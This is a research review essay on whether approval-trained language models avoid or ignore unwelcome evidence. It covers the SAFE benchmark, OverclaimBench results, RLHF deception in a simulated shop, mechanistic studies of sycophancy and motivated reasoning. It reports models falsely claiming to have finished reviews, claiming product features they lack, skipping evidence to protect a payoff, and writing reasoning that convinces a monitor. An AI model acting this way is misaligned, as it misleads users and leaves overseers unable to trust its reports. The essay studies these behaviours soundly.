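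Other critics question whether self-deceivers lose the knowledge. McKay, Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec (2011), in *Protesting too much*, say that von Hippel and Trivers neglect the moral downsides of deception and whether self-deceptive talk is credible. They suggest that people sometimes make such statements as signals to themselves, which would explain why what self-deceivers say often differs from what they truly believe. A model whose statements differed from its internal beliefs in a similar way would be closer to concealment than to ignorance.

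Egan (2011), in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, argues that self-deception has enough benefits of its own to have evolved without helping anyone deceive others. Similarly, a model might come to avoid learning certain things during training only because this saves effort.

Self-deception also has drawbacks. *It takes a thief to catch a thief* (2011) argues that people who cannot see their own deceit are likely to lose insight into deceit by others. Developers increasingly use AI models to review code written by other models, and a model that had learned to avoid unwelcome test results in its own work might do this less well. If its training also rewarded finding other agents' mistakes, that reward would discourage the avoidance, although the model could still learn to be thorough with other agents' code and careless with its own.

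## Do today's models avoid finding things out?

Training could reward strategic ignorance, but finished models may not show it. Tafveez's benchmark, SAFE, comes closest to testing whether they do.

### Inspect or deploy

Each prompt puts the model in charge of a launch, for instance as a clinical director deploying an emergency triage assistant. A successful launch earns 100 points, a launch that fails afterwards loses 150, and a delayed or cancelled launch scores nothing. Before deciding whether to launch, the model can inspect evidence such as a validation report. The prompt gives how often similar reports contained problems (10%, 40% or 70%), how serious those problems tended to be, and how many points the model loses by looking (0, 10, 30 or 60). The model answers INSPECT or SKIP and gives its reasons in three to five sentences.

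A fifth cost condition, called Extreme, replaces the points with a warning that asking for the report may trigger a mandatory review and end in cancellation. The evidence takes three forms: a named report, a report that may exist somewhere in the records, and general background records. These variations, across five fields of work, make 900 scenarios. Tafveez ran each one five times on four models: Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 and the older o3 from OpenAI. The table shows how often the models inspected a named report.

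| Model | Overall | Negligible problems | Serious problems | 10% chance of a problem | 70% chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 85% | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 39% | near 100% | 60% | 74% |
| o3 | 48.3% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |

A low rate isn't a sign of avoidance in itself, because a report can cost more than it is worth. Suppose that a problem would certainly make the launch fail, and that a model cancels if it finds one. Looking then saves 150 points whenever there is a problem. If the chance of a problem is $p$ and the price of looking is $c$, looking is worth on average

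$$150p - c$$

At a 10% chance of a problem, looking is worth 15 points before subtracting its price, so a model that only maximized points would give up 10 points to look but not 30. At 70%, looking is worth 105 points, more than any price in the benchmark. Across the twelve combinations of probability and price, the model would look in nine, skip in two and be indifferent in one. If the problem could never affect the launch, the model would give up no points to look.

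o3 did quite well by this standard. It inspected 89% of the time when the problem was serious and 15% of the time when it was negligible. Opus 4.8 often paid for reports that could not have changed a sensible decision. The standard is rough, because the prompts leave out how often a problem makes a launch fail. But it shows that the model that skipped the most reports wasn't necessarily trying to stay ignorant.

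Severity has the largest effect in the table, but this doesn't show whether models avoid unwelcome findings. A more serious problem is worse news but also more important to know about, so its importance could mask any avoidance. The kind of problem also changes with severity, from faulty documentation or reduced accuracy at the lower levels to bias against a protected group, with legal consequences, at the most serious level.

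The same difficulty arises when the probability of a problem varies, since looking is worth more when a problem is likely. Still, strong avoidance should make a model look less often as bad news becomes more likely, and the three models whose rates of looking had room to change all looked more often at 70% than at 10%. The only hint of a decline is that o3 looked slightly less often at 70% than at 40%.

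What the models learned affected their decisions. When a report revealed a problem that called for a halt, o3 halted in 88% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 94%, and both Claude models every time. This matters because a model that would launch regardless of what it found would gain nothing by not looking. Opus 4.8 had the lowest overall halt rate, at 53% of the cases it inspected, and Tafveez takes this as a sign that caution is a separate trait from willingness to look. But Opus 4.8 inspected many more of the trivial cases, where halting would have been a mistake, and that difference alone could produce a rate of about 53%.

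### A duty to fix what turns up

A further experiment is more revealing because it varies the consequences of looking. Tafveez used 50 scenarios, some chosen because models had tended to skip looking in them before. Models either lost 60 points for looking or lost nothing. In some prompts, a model that found problems had to fix them before launch, and some of these added that this "may delay or cancel the project."

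| What the prompt says about looking | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no duty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Free, duty to fix problems, possible cancellation | 100% | 90% | 100% | 40% |
| 60 points, no duty | 72% | 32% | 33% | 18% |
| 60 points, duty to fix problems, possible cancellation | 96% | little change | 55% | little change |

All four models always looked when looking was free and had no consequences. Adding the duty and the threat of cancellation made no difference to GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, but reduced how often o3 looked to 40%. When the prompt included the duty but not the threat, o3 looked 86% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 96%.

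Tafveez concludes that models skip evidence mainly because getting it takes resources or could reduce the payoff from deploying, not because knowing creates duties. On this reading, the experiment weakens the case that today's models are strategically ignorant.

But people who avoid information in the dictator game are also protecting a payoff. A decider who looks and finds that interests conflict must either give up a dollar or feel worse about keeping it. o3 had the same kind of reason not to look, since it could expect a better score if it didn't know. A duty that requires no sacrifice gives nobody a reason to stay ignorant, so if a model is deterred only by the version that requires one, its behavior matches what we would expect from strategic ignorance.

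The scoring shows when ignorance pays. Suppose there is a problem, and let $f$ be the chance that it makes the launch fail. Launching without looking then scores on average

$$100(1-f) - 150f = 100 - 250f$$

A model that looks and loses the project scores 0, so not looking is better whenever $f$ is below 0.4. The low-severity problem in SAFE is a calibration fault that affects about 2% of edge cases and does no direct harm, so $f$ is probably well below 0.4 there. Because of the duty, a model that finds this fault could lose the whole project, when it could otherwise launch anyway. The overall 40% doesn't show whether o3 skipped mainly in such cases or also when a failure was likely, which would be harder to defend.

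The comparison with people is limited because deciders in the dictator game can take the larger sum whatever they learn, and only their own feelings about it can stop them. For o3, the prompt imposed the consequence of finding out, so its position was more like that of a firm that must publish its test results, or of an assistant trained to report every failure it finds.

Tafveez's reading counts against the idea that models dislike knowledge or responsibility as such. The duty on its own reduced inspection by 14 percentage points for o3 and 4 for Sonnet 4.6. But when models lost 60 points for inspecting, it raised inspection from 33% to 47% for GPT-5.5 and from 72% to 92% for Opus 4.8. Tafveez suggests that talk of duties may make inspection look like part of the procedure. That could also explain why GPT-5.5 and both Claude models nearly always inspected in the Extreme condition, despite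 the risk of cancellation.

A separate check also singles out o3. Tafveez took cases in which a model had skipped under a duty and then removed the duty. This led o3 to inspect in 64% of 25 cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 8% of 25, while GPT-5.5 didn't change its decision in any of 23. (Opus 4.8 had no suitable cases.)

One of the four models passed up free evidence when finding something could have prevented the launch. This is fairly good evidence that a language model can avoid information for the sake of a payoff when the prompt states the terms. But the other three had the same incentive and mostly looked at the evidence, so the result isn't evidence of a general habit.

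### What the models said about skipping

None of the models stated a preference for not knowing. Another language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, sorted the stated reasons into categories. It put no skips under strategic ignorance and at least 99% under expected value, meaning the stated reason was that the benefit of looking was too small to justify it.

An answer counted as strategic ignorance only if the model presented ignorance itself as useful, as in the coding instructions' example, "I'd rather not know." Tafveez warns that the order of the coding steps favours the expected value label, because any comparison of costs and benefits can trigger it. This is true of decisions to inspect, but for decisions to skip, the classifier checked for strategic ignorance first, so a cost-benefit argument in the same answer would not have prevented that label.

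A bigger reservation is that Tafveez reports this result for the main experiment, in which a model could usually look and then launch anyway. That gives the model little reason to stay ignorant, so the absence of such statements isn't surprising.

The models' stated reasons were also a poor guide to what changed their decisions. When Tafveez replaced vague background records with a named report that might exist, the models switched to inspecting in 48% to 80% of the selected cases they had skipped, depending on the model. Yet they mentioned the change in only 20% to 68% of their new explanations. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, mentioned an increase in the chance of a problem in more than 90% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Tafveez therefore accepts that a model could avoid information without giving avoidance as its reason.

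Approval plays no part in SAFE. The model works for points, with no developer hoping for reassurance, in a single exchange that lists the option to look and how many points it would take. In ordinary use, an assistant has to notice for itself that it is missing something, and it may behave differently when the situation looks less like a test.

### Files left unopened

On longer jobs, agents often leave material unread and then imply that they read it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five review jobs, using a set of tests called OverclaimBench. One job was deciding whether to release a payments service, much like the release example. The files for each job fitted within every model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, so no model had to skip any for lack of space.

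The researchers used each run's log to check which files the agent had opened, counting a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. By this generous measure, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8% explicitly claimed to be complete and another 27.5% didn't mention the gap, so 80.4% were misleading. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The remaining 19.6% admitted that they hadn't covered everything, so an honest answer was clearly possible. (A language model judged what each review claimed, with the list of unopened files in front of it.)

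Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files.

| Review | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed to be complete | 58.2% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 76.8% |

When agents falsely claimed that a review was complete, they missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate they did when they opened every file. The misses presumably came from unread lines rather than the claim itself, since agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, but they at least warned the reader not to rely on the review.

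A misleading review reassures the developer about files the agent didn't read, and approval training might reward that reassurance. But OverclaimBench can't show why the agents stopped reading. They couldn't know which files contained defects before opening them, and the prompts didn't vary how welcome news of a defect would be. The agents could have left the same files unopened just to finish sooner.

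The false claims aren't examples of ignorance either. An agent may not know about a defect in a file it never opened, but it can tell from its own record of the session that it never opened the file. Claiming a full review is therefore closer to concealment, or to losing track of the work.

Delegation seems to make this harder to fix. In another 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues required or forbade the use of subagents, helper agents that the main agent can start. Agents required to use them more often opened every file, but 83% to 100% of their incomplete reviews were misleading, depending on the model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

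These rates don't apply to ordinary jobs. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files and scattered the evidence across them, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### What developers say about false completion claims

Developers have noticed the problem in their own models. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims." In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding traffic. Smyth and colleagues also cite an analysis of 20,574 sessions with coding agents, in which about 23% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour were inaccurate self-reports.

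According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributes o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts which looked successful. o3 also avoided free evidence in SAFE, which suggests a link between such rewards and avoiding evidence, but one model can't establish it. OpenAI's explanation is about what o3 claimed to have done, not whether it looked for problems, and a grader that judges success isn't necessarily judging what people like.

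As a remedy, OpenAI trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. OverclaimBench tested three GPT-5.6 models released after this change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. A model that learns to admit that a task can't be done may still not admit that it left a feasible task unfinished.

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways in which training could lead to false claims, although they tested neither. First, a grader who can't check the work may give a higher score to a report that claims to be complete than to one that discloses a gap, which is close to the approval argument. Second, the training tasks may have been easy enough that the model always did the work it reported. Doing the work and claiming to have done it would then always have been rewarded together, and the model would make the claim without doing the work only on more tedious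 jobs. This could happen even if no rater preferred reassurance, so false claims of completeness alone aren't evidence that raters dislike bad news.

### Summaries of unread records

What a prompt asks agents to produce can affect whether they read the available records. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) built four sets of records modelled on public services, including a city's participatory budget and a hospital's staffing plan. They ran ten models on these records 2,400 times, using four prompts.

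Three of the prompts set no task; one was "Do what you want." Agents given these prompts read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced something in only 18.7%. The fourth prompt asked for a short text file summarizing the files in the directory. With that prompt, agents produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only 50.0%, so in at least 36% of these runs an agent produced something without reading the records.

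Some agents may have thought it was enough to describe the folder, which they could do from the file names and an introductory README. Even so, agents read the records almost every time when nobody had asked for anything, which counts against the idea that models generally avoid finding things out. The contrast fits better with agents taking shortcuts to produce whatever the prompt requests.

The records contained facts that a public official might not want to hear, such as inequities that show up only when someone compares several files. But Kozachek and Srivastava didn't vary how welcome those facts would be, so their experiment can't distinguish avoidance from saving effort.

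Even when agents noticed a problem, they rarely dealt with it. Kozachek and Srivastava later added a fifth prompt, which told agents to look at the files and see what needed doing. Across nine of the models, agents given this prompt named at least one matter that needed a decision in 59% of runs but worked on one in only 3.1%. Some reports were also wrong even though the agents had read the files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35% of its runs with this prompt. Most of the models in the study are small or fairly old, so these rates may not apply to the strongest current agents.

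In 32.4% of the runs with no set task, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. The experiment gave it no way to contact a user, so these runs counted as inaction.

### Asking the user

Asking a clarifying question is another kind of inspection when the answer could spoil a pleasing response. An assistant about to say that a release looks fine might first ask, "Do any of your customers pay with foreign cards?" If some do, the assistant may have to withhold the reassurance.

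Shaikh and colleagues, whose 2023 study found that models asked fewer questions after preference training, also tracked how the change developed. They saved ten versions of a 7-billion-parameter model during training on example answers and ten more during preference training. They gave each version the same emotional-support conversations and checked whether it asked questions and acknowledged what people said at the points where human supporters had done so. The model's match with the human supporters showed no clear trend during training on examples, but it tended to get worse as preference training went on, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89.

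The same model asked fewer follow-up questions but acknowledged people more often. Acknowledgements rose from about 12% to 19% of its messages, although the margins of error just overlapped. Preference training may therefore have taught it to sound attentive without finding out more.

Telling a model to ask more questions didn't solve the problem. With such an instruction, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its messages, up from 11% and well above the human supporters' 28%. But it was still poor at asking them at the points where the supporters had. Similarly, a coding agent told to run more tests might run many and still miss the most relevant one.

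These models are no longer current, and Zheng and colleagues note that assistants increasingly ask clarifying questions. People often like being asked. In *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023), three annotators judged each of 100 ambiguous questions, such as "When did the £20 note come out?" Most annotators preferred to answer a clarifying question first for 59 of the questions, and preferred a list of answers covering every possible meaning for 33. The comparison didn't include a single confident answer that ignores the ambiguity, which is what an assistant usually gives when it doesn't ask.

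But answering clarifying questions also made people less careful in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. Those who had answered them accepted 52% of faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% among the others.

People who had answered the assistant's questions accepted 60% of faulty responses when the broken requirement concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned something else. For example, the assistant could respect someone's choice to install a smart lock themselves but recommend one that would arrive after the deadline. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering questions about a topic makes it feel settled, although people may also have looked less closely because the response matched their preference.

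If people like these were rating answers, approval training could lead models to ask more questions, partly because questions make raters less wary. The number of questions a model asks would then be a poor measure of whether it tries to find out what it needs to know.

A different reward can improve the questions a model asks. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to question another model playing a person with a hidden profile. A third model, which could see the profile, had already written an ideal answer for that person. The questioning model held ten conversations for each combination of person and task, and the researchers trained it on whichever conversation made the ideal answer most probable.

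After two rounds of this training, the model's answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. The training rewarded questions for the information they brought out, whether or not anyone enjoyed answering them. But the questions were about personal tastes and circumstances, such as what someone likes to cook, so the answers were unlikely to be bad news. The experiment shows that training can make a model better at asking questions, but it doesn't show that training would make a model ask about something its user hopes is fine.

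### Before and after approval training

Of the researchers discussed here, only Shaikh and colleagues compare models before and after training on human approval, and only Tafveez changes what a model could lose by knowing something.

| Study | Can the model choose to look? | Does the cost of knowing vary? | Before and after approval training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tafveez | Yes | Yes, through possible cancellation | No |
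| Smyth and colleagues | Yes, by opening files | No | No |
| Kozachek and Srivastava | Yes, by opening files | No | No |
| Shaikh and colleagues | Yes, by asking | No | Yes |
| Andukuri and colleagues | Yes, by asking | No | No, the reward was for useful questions |

Researchers could combine the two designs with few changes. Tafveez has published SAFE's code, so they could run its free-evidence prompts on versions of an open model saved before, during and after preference training. They would have to replace the points in the prompts with a developer who hopes to launch, since points aren't approval. If approval training teaches avoidance, the gap in how often the model seeks evidence with and without unwelcome consequences should widen as training proceeds.

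## Do trained models ignore what they already know?

An assistant may not need to run a test or open a file to notice a problem, because the fact it needs may already be in its prompt, or it may have learned the fact while training to predict text. If it still gives the pleasing answer, approval training may have erased the knowledge, left it in place but unused, or taught the assistant to contradict what it knows. The first two would be forms of ignorance, while the third is concealment.

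### Indifference to truth

People can also ignore a fact because they don't care whether what they say is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this kind of talk bullshit and distinguished it from lying. A liar has to believe she knows the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter says whatever will make the impression he wants, whether or not it is true.

*The Polite Liar* argues that a machine can meet this definition without having any state of mind, because the definition only requires a process that rewards convincing statements whether or not they are true. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) treat a model's internal representation of the world as its "effective belief". They mention the opposing view of Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu, who hold that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense and define its bullshit by what its designers intended.

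Researchers can measure indifference without settling that dispute. Liang and colleagues compare two numbers for each statement. The internal belief $p$ is the probability the model gives to the statement when it answers a multiple-choice question about it. The claim $y$ is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says that the statement is false. Their Bullshit Index is

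$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $\mu_1$ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, $\mu_0$ is its average belief in those it claims are false, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements it claims are true. The formula for $r$ gives the correlation between beliefs and claims. The index is near 1 when claims have little to do with beliefs. It is near 0 when claims follow beliefs closely, but also when they consistently reverse them, so Liang and colleagues check the sign of $r$ to tell sincerity from lying.

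For example, suppose that an assistant describes eight products. Its belief that a product has a certain feature is 0.9 for four of them and 0.1 for the other four, which makes $\sigma_p$ 0.4. If it claims the feature only for the first four, the index is 0. If it claims the feature for three products in each group, the index is 1. If it claims the feature for all of the first four and two of the others, then

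$$r = \frac{0.633 - 0.1}{0.4}\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} \approx 0.58$$

and the index is about 0.42.

A liar that reported all the good news and hid half of the bad would get the same index, so researchers still have to look at good and bad news separately. The index is also undefined for an assistant that claims every product has the feature, even though that assistant may be the most indifferent of all.

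### Good news in a simulated shop

Liang and colleagues separated good news from bad in an experiment with Marketplace, a simulated online shop where an assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The customer can see only the prices, but the assistant also has a list of features. The customer asks for a particular feature, and the list shows that the cheapest product has it, shows that the product lacks it, or doesn't specify. The researchers varied the information about the cheapest product because customers would be happiest to find what they want at the lowest price.

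They ran 3,600 of these scenarios on Llama-3-8b, an 8-billion-parameter model, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. Another language model classified what the assistant said about the feature.

| What the list says about the feature | Assistant says the product has it | Assistant is uncertain | Assistant says the product lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
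| Unspecified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

After training, the assistant usually told customers that the product had the feature, even when this contradicted the list. It also almost stopped admitting that it didn't know. More than 80% of the trained assistant's responses earned the top satisfaction rating.

One conversation with the older model Llama-2-7b shows the change. A customer wanted a television with an OLED display, but the list didn't specify the panel type for two of the three televisions. Before training, the assistant told the customer that this information was missing. After training, it said that those two "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks", which sounds like a description of an OLED screen.

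Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF amplifies deception substantially more when the truth is unknown, but the difference, though statistically clear, is fairly modest. The odds of a positive claim (the chance of making it divided by the chance of not making it) rose about 21-fold for unspecified features and about 16-fold for absent ones. For Llama-2-7b, they rose about 13-fold and 11-fold. So training mostly made both assistants claim features regardless of what was on the list.

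But the pleasing claim still came more easily when the assistant didn't have the bad fact, and a rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that the trained assistant could choose whether to read the list, that a share $s$ of the cheapest products have the feature, and that customers simply reward positive claims. If the assistant reads the list, the share of positive claims it makes is

$$0.978s + 0.679(1-s)$$

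If the assistant doesn't read the list and behaves as it did when the feature was unspecified, the share of good news is 0.845. Not reading produces more good news than reading whenever $s$ is below about 0.56. Before training, this threshold was 0.12, because an assistant that didn't know usually said so. For Llama-2-7b, training raised the threshold from 0.06 to 0.35.

In both models, approval training widened the range of cases in which not knowing would help the assistant please customers. But the experimenters imposed this ignorance by leaving the feature out of the list, so the results suggest how ignorance could help an assistant, not that a model would learn to seek it. With more training, an assistant might learn to claim absent features as readily as unspecified ones, and it would then gain nothing by staying ignorant.

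Liang and colleagues found that training changed the model's claims more than its beliefs. The model became much more likely to claim that features were present, especially when it believed they were probably absent, and its Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. They conclude that the model had become more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it.

This is evidence that training did not erase the model's knowledge, at least of facts in the prompt. But a multiple-choice question shows only that the model can find a fact when asked, not that it used the fact while writing to the customer. An assistant that never consulted the relevant line of the list could give the same answers as one that read the line and lied. The line must have had some influence, though, since the assistant claimed absent features less often than unspecified ones.

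Liang and colleagues also found a sharp rise in paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Each instance's estimated harm to the customer's eventual choice nearly doubled. Leaving out exactly the damaging fact doesn't prove that an assistant consulted it, because an assistant that had learned to mention only attractive features would leave out the same fact without considering it.

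### Does training erase stored knowledge?

The product list was in the prompt, so Marketplace provides little evidence about facts a model learned before approval training. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on human preference data. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a quiz built around common misconceptions, fell by 25% on average. Such a drop can make it look as if training erased facts the models had learned earlier.

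Most of the drop in scores came from the first stage of training, in which the models imitated responses that people had preferred, rather than from the later stage, in which they learned from comparisons of better and worse responses. A lower score could mean either that a model has lost a fact or only that it has become less likely to choose the answer that depends on it.

Researchers can get closer to an answer by looking inside the network. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. They gave a model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". While the model processed the false statement, they replaced its internal activity at one point with the activity recorded there for the true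 one. If this made the model call the false statement true, that point carried some of the relevant knowledge.

Du and colleagues repeated the swap for every word and every layer (one of the steps in the network's computation) to map where the model stored the facts. The maps from before and after post-training were almost identical, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher in the Llama-3.1-8B family. This also held for facts in the post-training data. Activity from the original model nearly always worked when the researchers copied it into the trained one, but copying in the other direction often failed. They infer that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge and adds new ones.

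They also found that a model's internal activity differs between true and false statements in a consistent direction, and that this direction was very similar before and after post-training.

These findings support the expectation that stored knowledge mostly survives approval training. But they come from simple statements about things like cities, number comparisons and Spanish translations, in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Users have no reason to dislike such facts, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to facts that make answers less popular. It also starts from facts that a model can already state, so it cannot detect cases where training never formed the knowledge.

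The claim that training leaves models unable to use some of their abilities has much weaker support. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) uses the term "learned incapacity" to describe a model's repeated refusals to evaluate its own provider, though it would evaluate other companies. The evidence is a single 86-turn conversation, which Lee analysed alone and without access to the model's internals. Lee makes no claim about what caused the refusals.

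### What a user's opinion does inside a model

Sycophancy tests are a convenient way to study unused knowledge. Researchers pick a question that a model answers correctly, add a line such as "I believe the right answer is B", where B is wrong, and see whether the model changes its answer. If it does, it evidently knew the right answer beforehand.

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a user's wrong opinion to multiple-choice questions for seven models of around 7 billion parameters. The models agreed with the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average. To find out when a model switches to the user's answer, they worked out which answer Llama 3.1 8B would favour if its computation stopped at each layer.

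The model didn't clearly favor either answer in the early layers. Without the opinion, it began to prefer the correct answer around layers 16 to 19, but with the opinion it never came to prefer that answer strongly. On this evidence, the opinion takes effect before the model has used its knowledge, so the model isn't settling on the right answer and then replacing it to please the user.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, identified some of the components responsible for this agreement. They studied three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, by copying internal activity from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it and checking whether this restored the correct answer. In Llama, information about the opinion reached the end of the prompt around layer 12, but the model didn't retrieve an answer until about layer 17,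 so the opinion could influence which answer it retrieved.

A few attention heads, components that move information between parts of a text, carried the opinion. When Chen and colleagues disabled these heads, most of the agreement disappeared, but accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. The other two models spread the opinion over more heads. The heads that later retrieved the answer were the same with or without an opinion, and they retrieved whichever answer the model was about to give.

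If the user only asks "Are you sure?", the model has no alternative answer to adopt. Chen and colleagues found that a separate set of heads then suppresses the model's original correct answer and promotes another. This looks more like contradicting knowledge than failing to use it, because the model has already given the right answer.

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues that models register the user's error even while agreeing. He ranked the attention heads in twelve open models by how differently they responded to true and false statements, and then to users with right and wrong opinions. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads appeared on both lists, far more than chance would predict.

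Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, raised its rate of sycophancy from 28% to 81%, so the signal in those heads had apparently been reducing sycophancy. When Meta updated the post-training of its 70-billion-parameter Llama model, sycophancy fell to about a tenth of its earlier level, but the shared heads remained.

Pandey's title claims more than this establishes. With the heads silenced, Gemma still judged factual statements as accurately as before (70%, compared with 69%). If it doesn't need the heads for this, they are not where it stores its knowledge of the facts, and their signal may be closer to a tendency to object. Pandey says he uses "lying" to mean a measurable difference in activity, not conscious knowledge or intent. The study is also a preprint by a single researcher.

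These results are less contradictory than they seem, because Wang and Chen looked for the correct answer, while Pandey looked for a sign that something was wrong. A model could contain a signal that "Sydney" is a poor answer to a question about Australia's capital without retrieving "Canberra". That signal would give an assistant a reason to check, much like the suspicion that Lynch requires for willful ignorance, but none of the three studies tests whether a model with this signal is more or less likely to look further.

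### Agreement without approval

A user's opinion might also change what the model believes, because the model treats the opinion as evidence and gives it too much weight. In that case, the model would not be ignoring its knowledge to please the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) makes this argument from tests of four recent models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna.

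Researchers took questions that the models answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer. The models followed such claims from both users and other sources, but they followed an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, far more often than they followed the user. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's. A model that optimised only for the user's approval should have switched to the user's answer instead.

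The researchers also varied the audience. They told the models in some prompts that the user would see the answer and might respond, and in others that only an independent grader would see it. The models agreed with the user's mistake about equally often in both cases.

This is good evidence that current models don't calculate each time whether agreeing will please someone, but weaker evidence about what training rewarded. Both prompts said that the score depended only on factual correctness, which may have made approval seem irrelevant even when the user was watching. And if agreement earned approval throughout training, a model might have learned a habit of agreeing that persists even when no one is there to approve.

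Older models suggest that some of the tendency comes before approval training. Wang and colleagues tested seven models, including OPT and Pythia, which had learned only to predict text. All seven agreed with users' wrong answers at least 46.6% of the time. Approval training cannot explain this in OPT and Pythia, although models that know few of the answers may be easy to sway.

If Shapira, Cheng and Orgad are right that a user's opinion can change a model's internal belief, it matters when researchers measure that belief. If they measure it before the user speaks, it may contradict the final answer and make the model appear to be lying, even though a later measurement may match the answer.

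Sycophancy scores can also mislead because a model that keeps its first answer looks more honest, when it may be ignoring new facts instead of facts it already knows. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. The suggested answer was correct in half of these cases, so Opus 5 was also rejecting corrections it should have accepted.

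### Reasoning towards a favoured answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This can help them use facts they would otherwise overlook, but they can also use the reasoning to defend a conclusion they already favour, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a model to favour certain choices and then gave it principles that required the opposite.

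The experiment had five versions, all using Llama 3 8B. One rewarded the model for recommending an immediate benefit over a larger, later one, and another rewarded the reverse. A third rewarded cautious choices, a fourth rewarded risky ones, and the fifth rewarded complying with harmful requests. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, and training made responses like the highest-scoring one more likely and responses like the lowest-scoring one less likely. After ten rounds, the model's responses usually earned close to the maximum score.

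Howe and Carroll then tested the model on new prompts that included the contrary principles and told it to reason through them step by step. The more training the model had received, the less often it followed the principles and the more it twisted them. In one case, the principles favoured long-term value, but the model recommended the immediate benefit, reasoning in part that "I may not even need it in a year."

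Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). To check these scores, one researcher rated 50 examples from one version of the experiment. The two sets of ratings matched exactly on 27 examples and were within one point of each other on 46. This is reasonable agreement, but the human rater was not independent of the study, and nobody checked the other four versions this way.

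The experiment has other limits. It used a single small model and about 60 test prompts per version, and the researchers ran each experiment once. The main prompt had the model state which answer it thought was right before it considered the principles, which encourages it to justify that answer afterwards. When Howe and Carroll removed this step, the model followed the principles more often, but in most versions it still followed them less as training went on.

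The rewards only simulated preferences. A fixed rule scored the responses in four of the five versions, and a copy of the model scored them in the other. The result is therefore evidence about reinforcement learning in general rather than human approval specifically, and it concerns instructions rather than facts.

Even so, the pattern could easily carry over to an unwelcome finding. The model discussed each principle at length, then interpreted it to suit the choice that training had rewarded. An assistant could similarly acknowledge a failed payment test but dismiss it, reasoning that the test environment was probably at fault and the release was fine. A reader of its reasoning might find the excuse convincing, as a small monitoring model sometimes did in Howe and Carroll's experiment.

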